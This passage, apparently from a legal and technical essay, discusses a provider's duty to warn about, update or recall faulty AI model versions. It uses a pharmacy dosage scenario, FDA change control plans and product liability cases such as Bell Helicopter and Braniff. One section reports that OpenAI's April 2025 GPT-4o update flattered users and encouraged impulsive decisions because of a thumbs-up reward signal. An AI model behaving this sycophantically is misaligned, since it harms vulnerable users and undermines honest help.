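The size of the step between versions matters too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well passages answer search queries, and checked the grades against human ones. With one widely used prompt, 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, compared with 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all grades. In that case, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

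The same update could also help one deployer and hurt another. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, agreement with the human graders on one of the two test collections fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with that prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a longer prompt that made the model work through a list of questions before grading. A provider cannot promise every customer an improvement if the result depends this much on the customer's own prompt. Yu and colleagues conclude that users should validate the prompt again after every update.

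### Moving old prompts to a new model

Deployers spend months refining their prompts, and they often say that a new model would force them to start again. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, offer some support for this. On a standard coding test, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.27% with a prompt written for GPT-4o and 98.37% with a prompt tuned for o3 itself. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 68.70% with a prompt tuned for GPT-5 and 79.47% with its own. (The main results table gives the same 68.70% for a GPT-4o prompt, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

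These gaps measure how much better the new model could have done. A deployer deciding whether to update needs to compare the old and new models on the same prompt. Wang and colleagues' results include that comparison, and it mostly favours updating. With GPT-4o's prompt unchanged, o3 beat GPT-4o on four of five coding tests, in one case by 48.61% to 5.45%, and lost by about two points on the fifth. Switching to Llama lowered scores on four of the five, but moving to another company's smaller model is not an update. If a model's successor does better even with the old prompt, wanting to rewrite the prompt first is a weak reason to delay. But these tests cover only coding, and a prompt full of rules about medical advice might not carry over as well.

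There is also evidence from a live service. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for call-centre staff. Unlike most of the developers in Kim's retirement study, Verint planned the move before the old model stopped working. It tested 11 candidates from several companies:

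- OpenAI's two open-weight models could not keep to the format that the product required.
- Amazon's Nova Micro gave about nine points fewer correct answers than the old model on Verint's own questions.
- Two others showed no clear gain, and one was too slow.

Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for the rest. Both answered more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku had.

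Casey and colleagues then tried to improve the old prompt for use with Nova 2 Lite by hand, with Amazon's prompt-rewriting tool, and with an automatic optimiser. The old prompt had carried over well, and none of the new versions was clearly better. The version from Amazon's tool did worse on one of the two question sets. The samples were small, with 51 of Verint's own questions and 200 public ones, so the tests could have missed a modest gain or loss.

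Verint also counted how often each model said that it did not know, because it considers that better than a confident wrong answer. On Verint's questions, Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer about 12% of the time and Qwen3-32B about 3%. A pharmacy should count this too, because a new model that declines less often will look more helpful in testing but may guess about doses that the old one would have left to a pharmacist.

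Other tests had mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts tuned on chess puzzles between models, which helped in 31 of 49 cases and hurt in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that a similar exchange among 11 models on a reading test lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. A deployer cannot know in advance how its own prompt will fare, so it has to test. Testing takes much less time if the deployer already keeps a set of questions with known answers, and one that never made such a set has a weak excuse for delay if testing took 90 days.

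### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known update that made a model worse is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI began sending to ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, but also by agreeing with their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people who had mental health difficulties or relied on the model emotionally.

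OpenAI had been trying to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. In the last stage of training, the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main scoring signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

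None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned misuse. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's own published rules for its models.

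OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that the release notes had said too little. It promised to test for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to list known limitations with each update.

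The April 25 version was an ordinary upgrade, released to make the model more pleasant and useful. The safety update was the rollback to an older model, so a rule that treated the newest release as the safest would have been wrong here. Anyone able to stay on the earlier version that weekend would have been better off, but ChatGPT's users had no such choice. Like the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024, the April 25 version hurt the people who got it immediately.

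The fault in OpenAI's update came to light within about three days of the first release, so a deployer that holds back ordinary new versions for a week or two would avoid many failures of this kind and lose little by waiting. The same delay is much harder to defend when the provider has said that the old version gives dangerous doses, because the deployer then knows what its customers risk each day. OpenAI could reverse the update only because it still had the old version ready to run. A deployer on a hosted model can go back only until the provider retires the old snapshot, which is an argument for keeping old versions available for a while after a safety fix.

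### Why medical systems need checking again

Medical software is the clearest case of required revalidation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including software that uses AI to read scans or estimate risk. The maker must generally apply again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under this rule, even a correction that makes a device much safer may need a new application.

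The reason is the same as in the 1,000-question example. There, the new version kept 875 of the old version's correct answers and got 25 wrong, and the old version's results could not show which 25. The FDA's decision rests on evidence about one version, so if the maker replaces the weights, someone has to run the tests again for each group of patients the device serves.

Waiting for a new review each time would keep faulty versions in use for longer, so Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on writing one for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in final form that August. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits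 and risks. It must also set the results that a new version has to achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

For example, the maker of software that flags bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan might allow a release only if the new version catches at least 95% of bleeds and does not get worse for any age group. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the tests must confirm that the change has not worsened performance it was not meant to affect. They add that a plan may cover a change for one defined group of patients.

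If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA says the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell, and the agency could seize it or seek a court order. But choosing not to make a planned change does not count as a departure, so the plan lets a maker install a fix quickly without obliging it to. The FDA also wants the labelling to tell users that they may have to install updates and that these may change how the device performs, so a clinic that ignored an update would find it hard to claim it had not been warned.

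If the pharmacy's assistant counted as a medical device, the plan would affect how a court saw the 90 days. A maker whose plan already covered corrections to dosage answers could not blame the FDA for any delay beyond the time the planned tests took. A maker without a plan might have a real excuse for not changing the model, but not for leaving its customers uninformed, because telling them to check every dose with a pharmacist does not require a new model.

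Plans of this kind suit makers that control their own models. If a device is built on a hosted model, the provider may retire that model with 60 days' notice and name a successor that did not exist when the maker wrote its plan. Makers would find it hard to describe such a change in advance in enough detail for the FDA to authorise it. The maker may then have to switch the device off or apply again, unless it has negotiated a longer notice period or runs an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

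## The provider's duty to warn those who stay on an old version

A provider can warn its customers on the day it finds a fault, long before it has a better model to offer them. Whether United States law requires the warning depends partly on whether the model counts as a product, because most American law on warnings after a sale concerns products. Courts have not settled whether an AI model, or an app built on one, is a product.

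### Is an AI model a product?

The seller of a defective product can face strict liability, while a business that provides a service is usually liable only for negligence. An injured customer therefore has an easier case if the law treats the pharmacy's AI assistant as a product.

Garcia v. Character Technologies is the leading case. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), the judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions in it.

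This line is hard to draw for a dosage answer. "Take eight tablets a day" is the output of a faulty system, but it is also information, and American courts have generally refused to treat published information as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had become gravely ill after using an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had classed as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Someone who asks an assistant how much medicine to take uses the answer much as a pilot uses a chart, so the pharmacy's customer would have a fair but uncertain argument that the answer is a product.

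The claim against Google matters more to providers. Garcia could argue that Google had made a component part of the app. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, she alleged that Google first built the underlying model and took a substantial part in integrating it. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which designing car seats together with Saturn did not make a company a substantial participant. A provider that sells the same hosted model to thousands of businesses looks more like the seat maker. The customer would then have to show that the model itself was defective, which should be easier when the model answers a plain question with a dangerous dose.

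No appeals court reviewed the decision. The parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Lawyers disagree about what the decision established. Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as a rejection of the argument that software is never a product. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), reads it as leaving the question open. Both readings are possible because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

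Trial courts also disagree about whether apps in general are products, as Sanchez (2026) explains in *Are Apps Products?* One approach, from the federal litigation over social media addiction, is to look at an app's particular functions rather than the whole app. By contrast, the Minnesota law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually seen software as a service.

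Other suits have followed, though none seems to have produced a ruling on the question by early December 2026. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the California Superior Court combined a group of suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. The National Law Review counts twelve suits in the group, with failure to warn among the claims. In April, a federal judge let another suit, Lyons v. OpenAI, go ahead, but the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the issue was whether to wait for a similar state case.

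Google and OpenAI dispute that product liability applies to their chatbots. Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs do not suit it, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI, defending suits over a shooting at Florida State University, says ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Courts may soon have to consider chatbots' medical answers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, and the harms they allege include dangerous medical advice, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

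A provider can still be liable for negligence even if a court agrees that its model is a service and not a product. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes a 2023 ruling in which a California court held that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims proceed. A jury found against Instagram and YouTube in March 2026. Some states also treat the duty to warn after a sale as part of negligence law, so that duty may apply to a provider whose model is legally a service.

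### Section 10 of the Restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which set out American judge-made law as a series of rules. They bind nobody until a court adopts them. Section 10 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) makes a seller liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned. A reasonable seller would do so when four conditions all hold:

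1. The seller knows, or ought to know, of a substantial risk that the product will injure people or damage property.
2. The seller can identify those it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The judge first checks whether there is enough evidence for each condition. If there is, the jury decides whether the seller did what it should have done.

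Most states accept some version of the duty. *Proximity-Driven Liability* (Bryant Walker Smith, 2013) cites a count of more than thirty, and another assessment that section 10 had met with a mixed but generally favourable reception. New Jersey imposes the duty by statute for dangers that a maker discovers after the product leaves its control, according to the law firm Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, argues that Arkansas has no such duty.

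In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a federal court predicted that New Hampshire would adopt section 10 and let a claim against Textron, a golf car maker, go to trial. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a Textron golf car that a racetrack had leased for a race weekend. The only warning was on the dashboard, where a rider on the back would not see it. In 2003, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back, but Textron did not do so until 2008.

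The racetrack argued for the duty to warn alongside Jenks, because it had its own claim against Textron. A pharmacy chain facing an injured customer's claim would have the same reason to argue that the provider never warned it.

Pennsylvania's Superior Court, by contrast, refused to adopt section 10 in DeSantis v. Frick Company (1999). Angela DeSantis, a worker, had died after inhaling ammonia from a ruptured valve on an industrial freezer sold in 1964. By the early 1990s the industry had devices that made such ruptures much less likely, but the freezer's maker had not told its old customers about them. Writing for the court, Judge Lally-Green objected that section 10 would let a plaintiff win without proving that the product was defective when sold, and that it brought the reasonable person of negligence law into strict liability. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has since relaxed the separation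 between negligence and strict liability, in Tincher v. Omega Flex (2014), which weakens her second objection.

### Warning of a danger or announcing an improvement

Judge Lally-Green relied on Lynch v. McStome (1988), in which an escalator stopped abruptly and injured a rider. The manufacturer had since developed brakes that stopped more gradually but had not told the owners of older escalators about them. The court held that the seller of a sound machine has no duty to tell past customers about later safety advances, though it accepted that a seller must warn them if it learns that the machine was defective from the start.

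This fits the difference between upgrades and safety updates. A provider that releases a model with better average scores has no duty to notify everyone still using the old one. But if it learns that the old model doubles some children's doses, it is like a manufacturer that discovers a defect that was present when its product was sold. A snapshot's weights don't change, so any fault in them was there from the first day, even if nobody noticed for a year. Pennsylvania's narrower rule could therefore apply to the pharmacy's snapshot if a court treats the model as a product.

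A model can become dangerous because the facts have changed since its release. Suppose regulators halve the maximum dose of a medicine six months after the provider released the snapshot. The model's answers about the dose were right when the chain first bought access but are dangerous now. Section 10 covers this danger, but the Pennsylvania rule probably doesn't.

### The four conditions in the pharmacy case

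The provider knew of the danger by day 0, when it announced the correction. It probably knew earlier, because someone had to notice the wrong doses before the provider could train a model to avoid them. If that training took three months, the duty to warn may have begun three months before the successor existed. In the earlier figures, the old version answered 1 in 100 dosage questions dangerously at a single chain, and the provider can see how many other customers use the same snapshot.

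The provider can also identify whom to warn, because it knows which account is calling the old snapshot and has an email address for it. It does not know who the pharmacy's customers are, but this part of section 10 requires only that the seller can identify the people it might warn, who need not be the people in danger.

It is less clear that the provider can assume the chain is unaware of the danger. In Jenks, Textron argued that the racetrack's staff knew the back of a golf car was risky. The court replied that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume, whatever the victim actually knew. A provider that has seen dosage questions reach the old snapshot for 30 days has little reason to assume that the chain understands the danger.

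A hosted provider can easily warn its customers. It can email the account, post a notice on the billing page, and attach a warning to each reply it sends to the chain's software. The chain can act on the warning the same day by sending dosage questions to a pharmacist.

Warning users is a small burden because a message costs almost nothing to send. A provider may object more to stating in writing that its model is dangerous, because plaintiffs will quote the statement and customers may leave. A court is unlikely to accept either concern as a reason not to warn users.

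The publisher of an open-weight model has a much better defence, because it may have no way to contact many of the people running copies. But a reasonable publisher would still post the warning where people download the weights, since this takes very little effort.

### How closer contact widens the duty

The Restatement's drafters limited the duty because they thought warnings after a sale were hard to deliver and always costly. Smith argues that this view dates from before companies stayed connected to their products after selling them. He calls this change proximity, meaning a seller's growing information about, access to and control over its products, their users and their uses.

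A company's proximity to its products and customers weakens the drafters' reasons for caution. They thought it was usually too burdensome for a maker to watch how its product performs in use, but many companies now do this for their own purposes. A seller can identify its customers from service contracts, leases and licence agreements. Some products can deliver the warning themselves. Smith concedes that reaching the last few people at risk may still be expensive, but warning most of them may not be.

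Judges could handle those last few cases in two ways. If they define the duty broadly, a jury decides whether the seller tried hard enough to protect this victim, by warning either the victim or the user whose actions contributed to the injury. If they define it narrowly, the judge may decide that the seller owed this victim no duty. The broad definition suits the pharmacy's customer, whom the provider could protect only by warning the pharmacy chain.

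Smith was writing about cars in 2013 and predicting what courts could do, but his argument fits a hosted model better than a car. A car maker with a data link can learn that a brake is failing, but it doesn't have the car, whereas a hosted provider produces every answer on its own computers. Smith also points out that a seller may have to answer for defects in units it sells after learning of a danger, even if it could not have known when it sold the first ones. By that reasoning, the customer could argue that the provider supplied the answer on day 40 knowing that the model's dosage answers were unsafe. Smith argues that a seller's continuing connection to its product could support a duty to update as well as to warn.

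A weakness of this argument is that it gives sellers a reason not to look for dangers. A provider that promises business customers not to store their prompts will learn of fewer wrong doses, and so have fewer dangers to warn about. But section 10 also covers risks that a seller should know about, so a provider that advertises its model for health questions could not excuse itself by never testing the doses the model gives.

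### What an adequate warning says

Berkebile v. Brantly Helicopter (1975), a Pennsylvania case about a fatal crash, gives a useful test for warnings. The pilot had a flight manual and a cockpit placard. The court said the jury should ask whether these made him aware of the danger of losing power and of the need to react almost at once.

A retirement notice to the pharmacy chain might read, "This model retires on March 1. Please move to its successor before then." A real warning might read, "In our tests this model gave a dangerous dose in about 1 in 100 dosage answers, most often for children. Stop using it for dosage questions now. If you cannot move to the successor today, send those questions to a pharmacist."

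The retirement notice does not mention any danger. A chain given 60 days to move will reasonably conclude that the old model is fit to use for 60 days, and may schedule the work for the seventh week. The notice can therefore meet the duty to warn only if the chain already knew about the doses from another message.

The provider's announcement on day 0 is somewhere in between. The provider said that the successor corrects dangerous dosage answers, so a careful reader could work out that the old model still gives them. But it presented this as a merit of the new model and didn't say how often the fault occurs, which patients are at risk, or that the chain should act before it finishes testing. If the provider only posted the announcement on its website, the chain may never have seen it.

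A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" is weaker still, because it applies equally to the faulty and corrected versions. Advertising can also undercut a good warning. The state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. A provider that advertises a model this way and sends its warnings only to developers will find it harder to argue that it made the danger clear.

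Two former drafters of the Restatement, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, want plaintiffs to propose a reasonable alternative warning that the seller could have given, according to a review on the law journal site Jotwell. Many plaintiffs would struggle to do this, but the pharmacy's customer could take the wording from the provider's own test results.

### Does a warning shift the risk?

Suppose that the provider sends the clear warning on day 0 and the chain carries on as before. The case for leaving the loss with the chain has four premises:

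1. Before the warning, the provider knew of the danger and the chain did not.
2. The warning gave the chain what it needed to judge the danger and avoid it.
3. The chain could have avoided the harm at reasonable cost.
4. Whoever knows of a danger, can avoid it at reasonable cost and carries on regardless should bear the loss that follows.

The wording of the warning is usually the evidence that settles what the chain knew. The chain could easily have avoided the harm, since it employs pharmacists, but so could the provider, by filtering dosage answers from the old snapshot. If the law puts the loss on whoever could easily have prevented it, it has a reason to divide the loss between them.

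A chain that loses its own money should bear the loss if it knowingly accepted the danger. That principle does not justify making the customer who took the overdose bear the loss, because the customer neither knew of the danger nor chose the old version. At most, it justifies moving the loss from the provider to the chain, which does not help a customer whose chain has gone bankrupt.

In Walton v. Avco (1992), another Pennsylvania case, Avco had made a helicopter engine with a defective oil pump. When it learned of the defect, it sent the helicopter's maker, Hughes, a notice describing the problem and detailing how to fix it. Hughes never passed the notice on. A year later a service company overhauled one of these engines without repairing the pump, and the helicopter crashed, killing the pilot and a passenger. The courts held Hughes liable for failing to warn, and Avco liable because the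 engine had been defective from the start. On that approach, a provider with a defective AI model does not escape liability to the victim by sending a good warning.

If a provider gave no warning, there is still the question of whether a good one would have changed anything. In sixteen states, courts can presume that a person would have heeded an adequate warning, according to *What is the “Heeding Presumption” in Products Liability Warnings Cases?* from ALFA International, a network of law firms. The Restatement's drafters thought courts should not follow that presumption. Car recalls give them some support, since many owners leave even free safety repairs undone. A provider that sent only a retirement notice might argue that a chain slow to act on it would have been just as slow to act on a warning. That argument is not very strong, because people may well treat a poisoning risk differently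 from a retirement date.

### Relying on the chain to pass the warning on

The provider's warning goes to a manager or developer at the chain, but the person who gets hurt is a customer. Under American law, a warning should generally reach the person who uses the product. In Feasel v. Tracker Marine (2021), Utah's Supreme Court held that a maker must adequately warn the ultimate user about hidden dangers, according to the American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2022).

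Sellers that rely on a knowledgeable intermediary are an exception. Drug makers are the classic example, since they normally meet their duty by warning the prescribing doctor. Some courts apply a similar rule to suppliers of industrial materials. In Webb v. Special Electric (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty by adequately warning a buyer, or by selling to one that already knows of the danger, if it actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to warn later users. Whether the reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and how feasible it would be to warn users directly.

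The pharmacy chain is a good intermediary in some respects, because it knows medicines, talks to the customers, and has its own legal duties towards them, while the provider has no practical way to write to those customers. But the chain is not an expert in language models, so it depends on the provider to learn that this snapshot makes mistakes that another does not. The exception therefore helps only a provider that has given the chain a specific warning. It would help much less if the deployer were a hobbyist running a free symptom checker, because the provider would have little reason to expect the hobbyist to pass the warning on.

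A provider's reliance on an intermediary to act on a warning can also become unreasonable over time. A drug maker rarely learns whether a doctor passed a warning on, but a hosted provider can see on day 10, and again on day 30, that the chain's requests still go to the old snapshot. The chain may have responded in another way, by putting its own filter in front of the snapshot or telling its customers to check every dose. But if the provider can see dosage questions arriving and the model still answering them, it has good evidence that the warning has not worked. At that point, it seems unreasonable for the provider to keep sending the same email to the same address and rely on the chain to act on it.

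### Missed warnings and too many warnings

Some warnings, like the retirement notices and recall letters that went to out-of-date addresses, never reach anyone who can act on them. Section 10 does not require a seller to reach everyone, but a reasonable seller uses the channels it has. For a hosted provider, that includes asking for a second contact and calling large customers whose services affect health.

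If a provider marks every release as a safety matter, its customers will learn to ignore the warnings. The condition that the risk must justify the burden helps prevent this by letting a provider stay silent about small faults and improvements. The provider can also send danger warnings separately from its release notes and retirement notices, and only to accounts that use the affected version. A hospital that gets two such warnings a year is much more likely to read them than one that gets two a week.

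## Whether a provider must repair, recall or switch off an old version

If a provider's warnings have no effect, it could still correct the old snapshot's dosage answers or stop giving them, because it runs the snapshot on its own computers. American courts have mostly refused to make sellers take such steps.

A warning leaves those in the supply chain to decide what to do. A repair removes the danger while the product stays in use, for example when a provider adds a filter to a model's answers about dosage. In a recall, a seller tries to repair products it has already sold or remove them from use. Judges often also use the word "retrofit", which means fitting a new safety part to an old machine. Retiring a model snapshot works like a recall that reaches every customer, but a provider may do it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as freeing up computers.

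### Section 11 of the Restatement

Under section 11 of the Restatement (Third), a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller voluntarily starts one. In either case, the seller is liable only if it fails to act as a reasonable person would in recalling the product and that failure causes injury or property damage.

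Under section 11, a seller that does nothing is in a better legal position than one that starts a recall and handles it badly. According to Smith, the drafters covered voluntary recalls because they thought a company should not face a lighter obligation for acting just before a regulator would have forced it to.

On the Drug and Device Law blog, Bexis lists state high courts that have refused to go further, including those of New York, Illinois, Michigan, Hawaii, Kentucky and Kansas. Federal judges have predicted the same result in many more states. Bexis writes from the manufacturers' side, but Smith, who expects the duty to grow, also calls the duty rare.

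The courts' reasons mostly concern cost and who should decide on a recall. A Georgia appeals court pointed out in Ford v. Reese (2009) that finding and replacing mass-market products can cost enormous sums, which buyers end up paying. The Kentucky and Kansas supreme courts thought that agencies can weigh the costs and benefits of a recall better than courts can. The Restatement adds that if every safer model triggered a duty to recall the last one, improving a product would become ruinously expensive.

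In Modelski v. Navistar (1999), an Illinois appeals court declined to impose a duty to retrofit older products. Joseph Modelski bought a second-hand tractor in 1989, 32 years after it was built, and died two years later when the mower it was pulling struck him. His estate argued that the bolts under the seat had worked loose, throwing him off, and that the manufacturer should have fitted a safety device to tractors already in use. The court worried that such a duty would amount to making manufacturers "insure that their products will always comply with current safety standards". It preferred to leave the matter to the legislature, which could decide which products the duty covered and when it ended.

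The estate still got a new trial on its claim that the original design was careless. Typically, if the danger existed at the time of sale, the victim can sue over the sale and gains little from a separate claim about recall. New York's highest court made the same point in Adams v. Genie Industries (2010), where the plaintiff's reasons for a recall were the same reasons the maker should not have sold the machine.

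### Two air crashes

The best-known decisions on the other side concern aircraft. *Noel v. United Aircraft Corporation*, a 1965 decision by the Third Circuit federal appeals court, arose from the crash of an airliner off New Jersey in 1956, after a propeller began to spin too fast and the crew could not stop it. United Aircraft, which made the propeller system, had a device called Pitch Lock that limited such overspeeds. Some Douglas planes had carried it since January 1956, but United had not adapted it for the Lockheed plane that crashed. The trial judge held that United had a "continuing duty" to improve its propellers because lives depended on them.

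The appeals court upheld the finding of liability, but its support for the new duty was weak. When United asked for a rehearing, the majority added two grounds that were more conventional. United had delivered a defective system after 10 serious and 57 lesser accidents with the same design, and it had not told the airline about them. Judge Hastie wrote that the continuing duty "may well be unsound" and voted with the majority only because United had failed to warn the airline. Two other judges dissented, and Chief Judge Biggs objected that the duty seemed to last as long as anyone used the product.

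In *Braniff Airways, Inc. v. Curtiss-Wright Corporation* (1969), another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, set a narrower rule and said it did not need to adopt *Noel*. An airliner had crashed near Miami in 1958 after a cylinder broke away from one of its engines. There was evidence that the engine's maker had known of similar failures for about eight months and had done nothing effective. The court held that a maker that learns of a dangerous design defect in a product such as an aircraft engine must remedy it or, if a complete remedy is not feasible, at least warn users and tell them how to reduce the danger.

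The Braniff rule applies when a defect is known, whereas the Noel rule applies when the product could be improved. For AI models, that is roughly the difference between a safety update and an upgrade. In the pharmacy chain's case, Braniff would require the provider to fix the doses if it could, and a warning would not be enough if a filter could correct them. But Braniff has not had much influence. The court was apparently applying Florida law, and Bexis cites later federal rulings that Florida recognises no duty to recall or retrofit.

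### The owner who kept the old blade

The case closest to a declined update is *Bell Helicopter Co. v. Bradshaw*, decided by the Texas Court of Civil Appeals in 1979. On July 20, 1975, a tail rotor blade broke off a Bell helicopter, and the crash severely injured the pilot and two passengers, Phil Bradshaw and Maurice Hunsaker.

The blade was a type 102, which Bell had designed to last 600 hours in commercial use, and it had flown for longer than that. The 102 was safe if owners checked it for cracks every day and replaced it on time, but by 1970 Bell knew that many did not. It therefore designed the type 117, which tolerated damage better, lasted 2,500 hours and needed less inspection. The 117 went on sale in 1970, and nobody at the trial had heard of one failing in flight.

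Bell knew most about the danger. Its blade designer, product support engineer and chief pilot all thought the 117 blade should replace the 102, and the support engineer testified that safety had required the change since 1970. Joe Ingle, who owned the helicopter, knew the new blade existed because Bell had written to him about it. But Bell's 1970 bulletin described the 117 only as longer-lasting and more tolerant of damage, and Ingle said he did not know he needed to switch.

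Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal power to make owners switch. It proposed an order, which Bell supported, but dropped it after a helicopter trade association objected. Bell could still have had blades replaced through its authorised service stations, which had to follow its bulletins. One of them, Houston Helicopters, owned this helicopter from 1969 to 1973 and would have changed the blades if Bell had told it to. After the crash, Bell issued a bulletin requiring replacement, and the 102 went out of use on that model.

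Houston Helicopters left the old blades on and sold the helicopter to Ingle, who also kept them. Replacing the system would have cost about $2,700, and the court thought money was Ingle's only reason for not doing so. The jury also found that Ingle and the pilot had been negligent in maintaining and operating the blades. An expert said the crack was long enough to see about 90 minutes before the blade broke.

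The court held Bell liable under both strict liability and negligence. On strict liability, it reasoned that Bell had regained control of the helicopter while one of its service stations owned it, so the 1973 sale to Ingle counted as a sale of a dangerous product. On negligence, it declined to adopt Noel but held that because Bell had taken on the job of replacing the old blades, it had to finish by reasonable means. Bell could have ordered the change through its stations or recommended it in words that made the danger plain.

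The jury put 44% of the negligence on Bell, 44% on Ingle and 12% on the pilot. Even so, under the Texas law of the time, the court made Bell reimburse the other two for whatever they had to pay the passengers. The judges said this might be shocking, since Ingle and the pilot were arguably far more to blame.

Ingle is in much the same position as the pharmacy chain. The maker told him about a better version in a message that read like an advertisement, and he decided that changing was not worth the money. The provider's announcement on day 0 has the same weakness as Bell's 1970 bulletin. The provider can also act more directly than Bell could, since it does not need a service station to reach the product.

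The court also wrote that once Bell had a design it knew to be safer, it owed users a duty not to allow the old one to be used. Later courts have not taken this literally. If they did, every provider would have to withdraw each model as soon as it had a safer one. In Syrie v. Knoll International (1984), a federal appeals court read Texas law as imposing such duties only on a maker that assumes them by regaining some control of the product.

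### Do remote updates remove the reasons for the rule?

A hosted provider never gives up control of its model, so it cannot easily use loss of control as a defence. Smith argues that the old cases were about products that left their makers for good, and that connected products are different.

If a company sells software by subscription or updates it automatically, each update is arguably a new sale. Smith gives the example of a home security system whose software the seller updates a year after the purchase. A court would ask what the seller knew when it updated the software, at least about the changes it made and perhaps about related changes it could have made. The victim would then have an ordinary claim about a defective design, and would not need to show that the seller had a duty to recall.

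The continuing relationship may also support a duty. A legal scholar who opposes a duty to update found three conditions in the cases that accepted one. The danger must be so exceptional that a warning will not protect people, and the maker must be able both to find the owners and to regain control of the product. Smith observes that connected products meet the last two conditions. Licences and terms of use can add legal control to technical control. He also suggests that some remote updates amount to a "virtual recall", so section 11 would require the seller to use reasonable care once it begins one.

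Smith accepts that legislatures and agencies may still be better placed than judges to create a duty to supply updates. He also accepts that, since updates can be costly to develop and test, the duty may push companies to sell products that they cannot update. He argues that selling such a product might itself be a design defect, but no court he cites has held that.

Smith also argues, following the law professor Richard Epstein, that product liability tends to shift responsibility for safety from the person who has the product to someone with less control over it. That is a good argument about a 1957 tractor in a farmer's barn, but it does not fit a hosted model, because the chain never possesses the weights and cannot alter them. The chain does control the surrounding service, including whether a pharmacist checks the answers, so the argument still supports leaving the chain with part of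 the responsibility.

### Switching off a hosted snapshot

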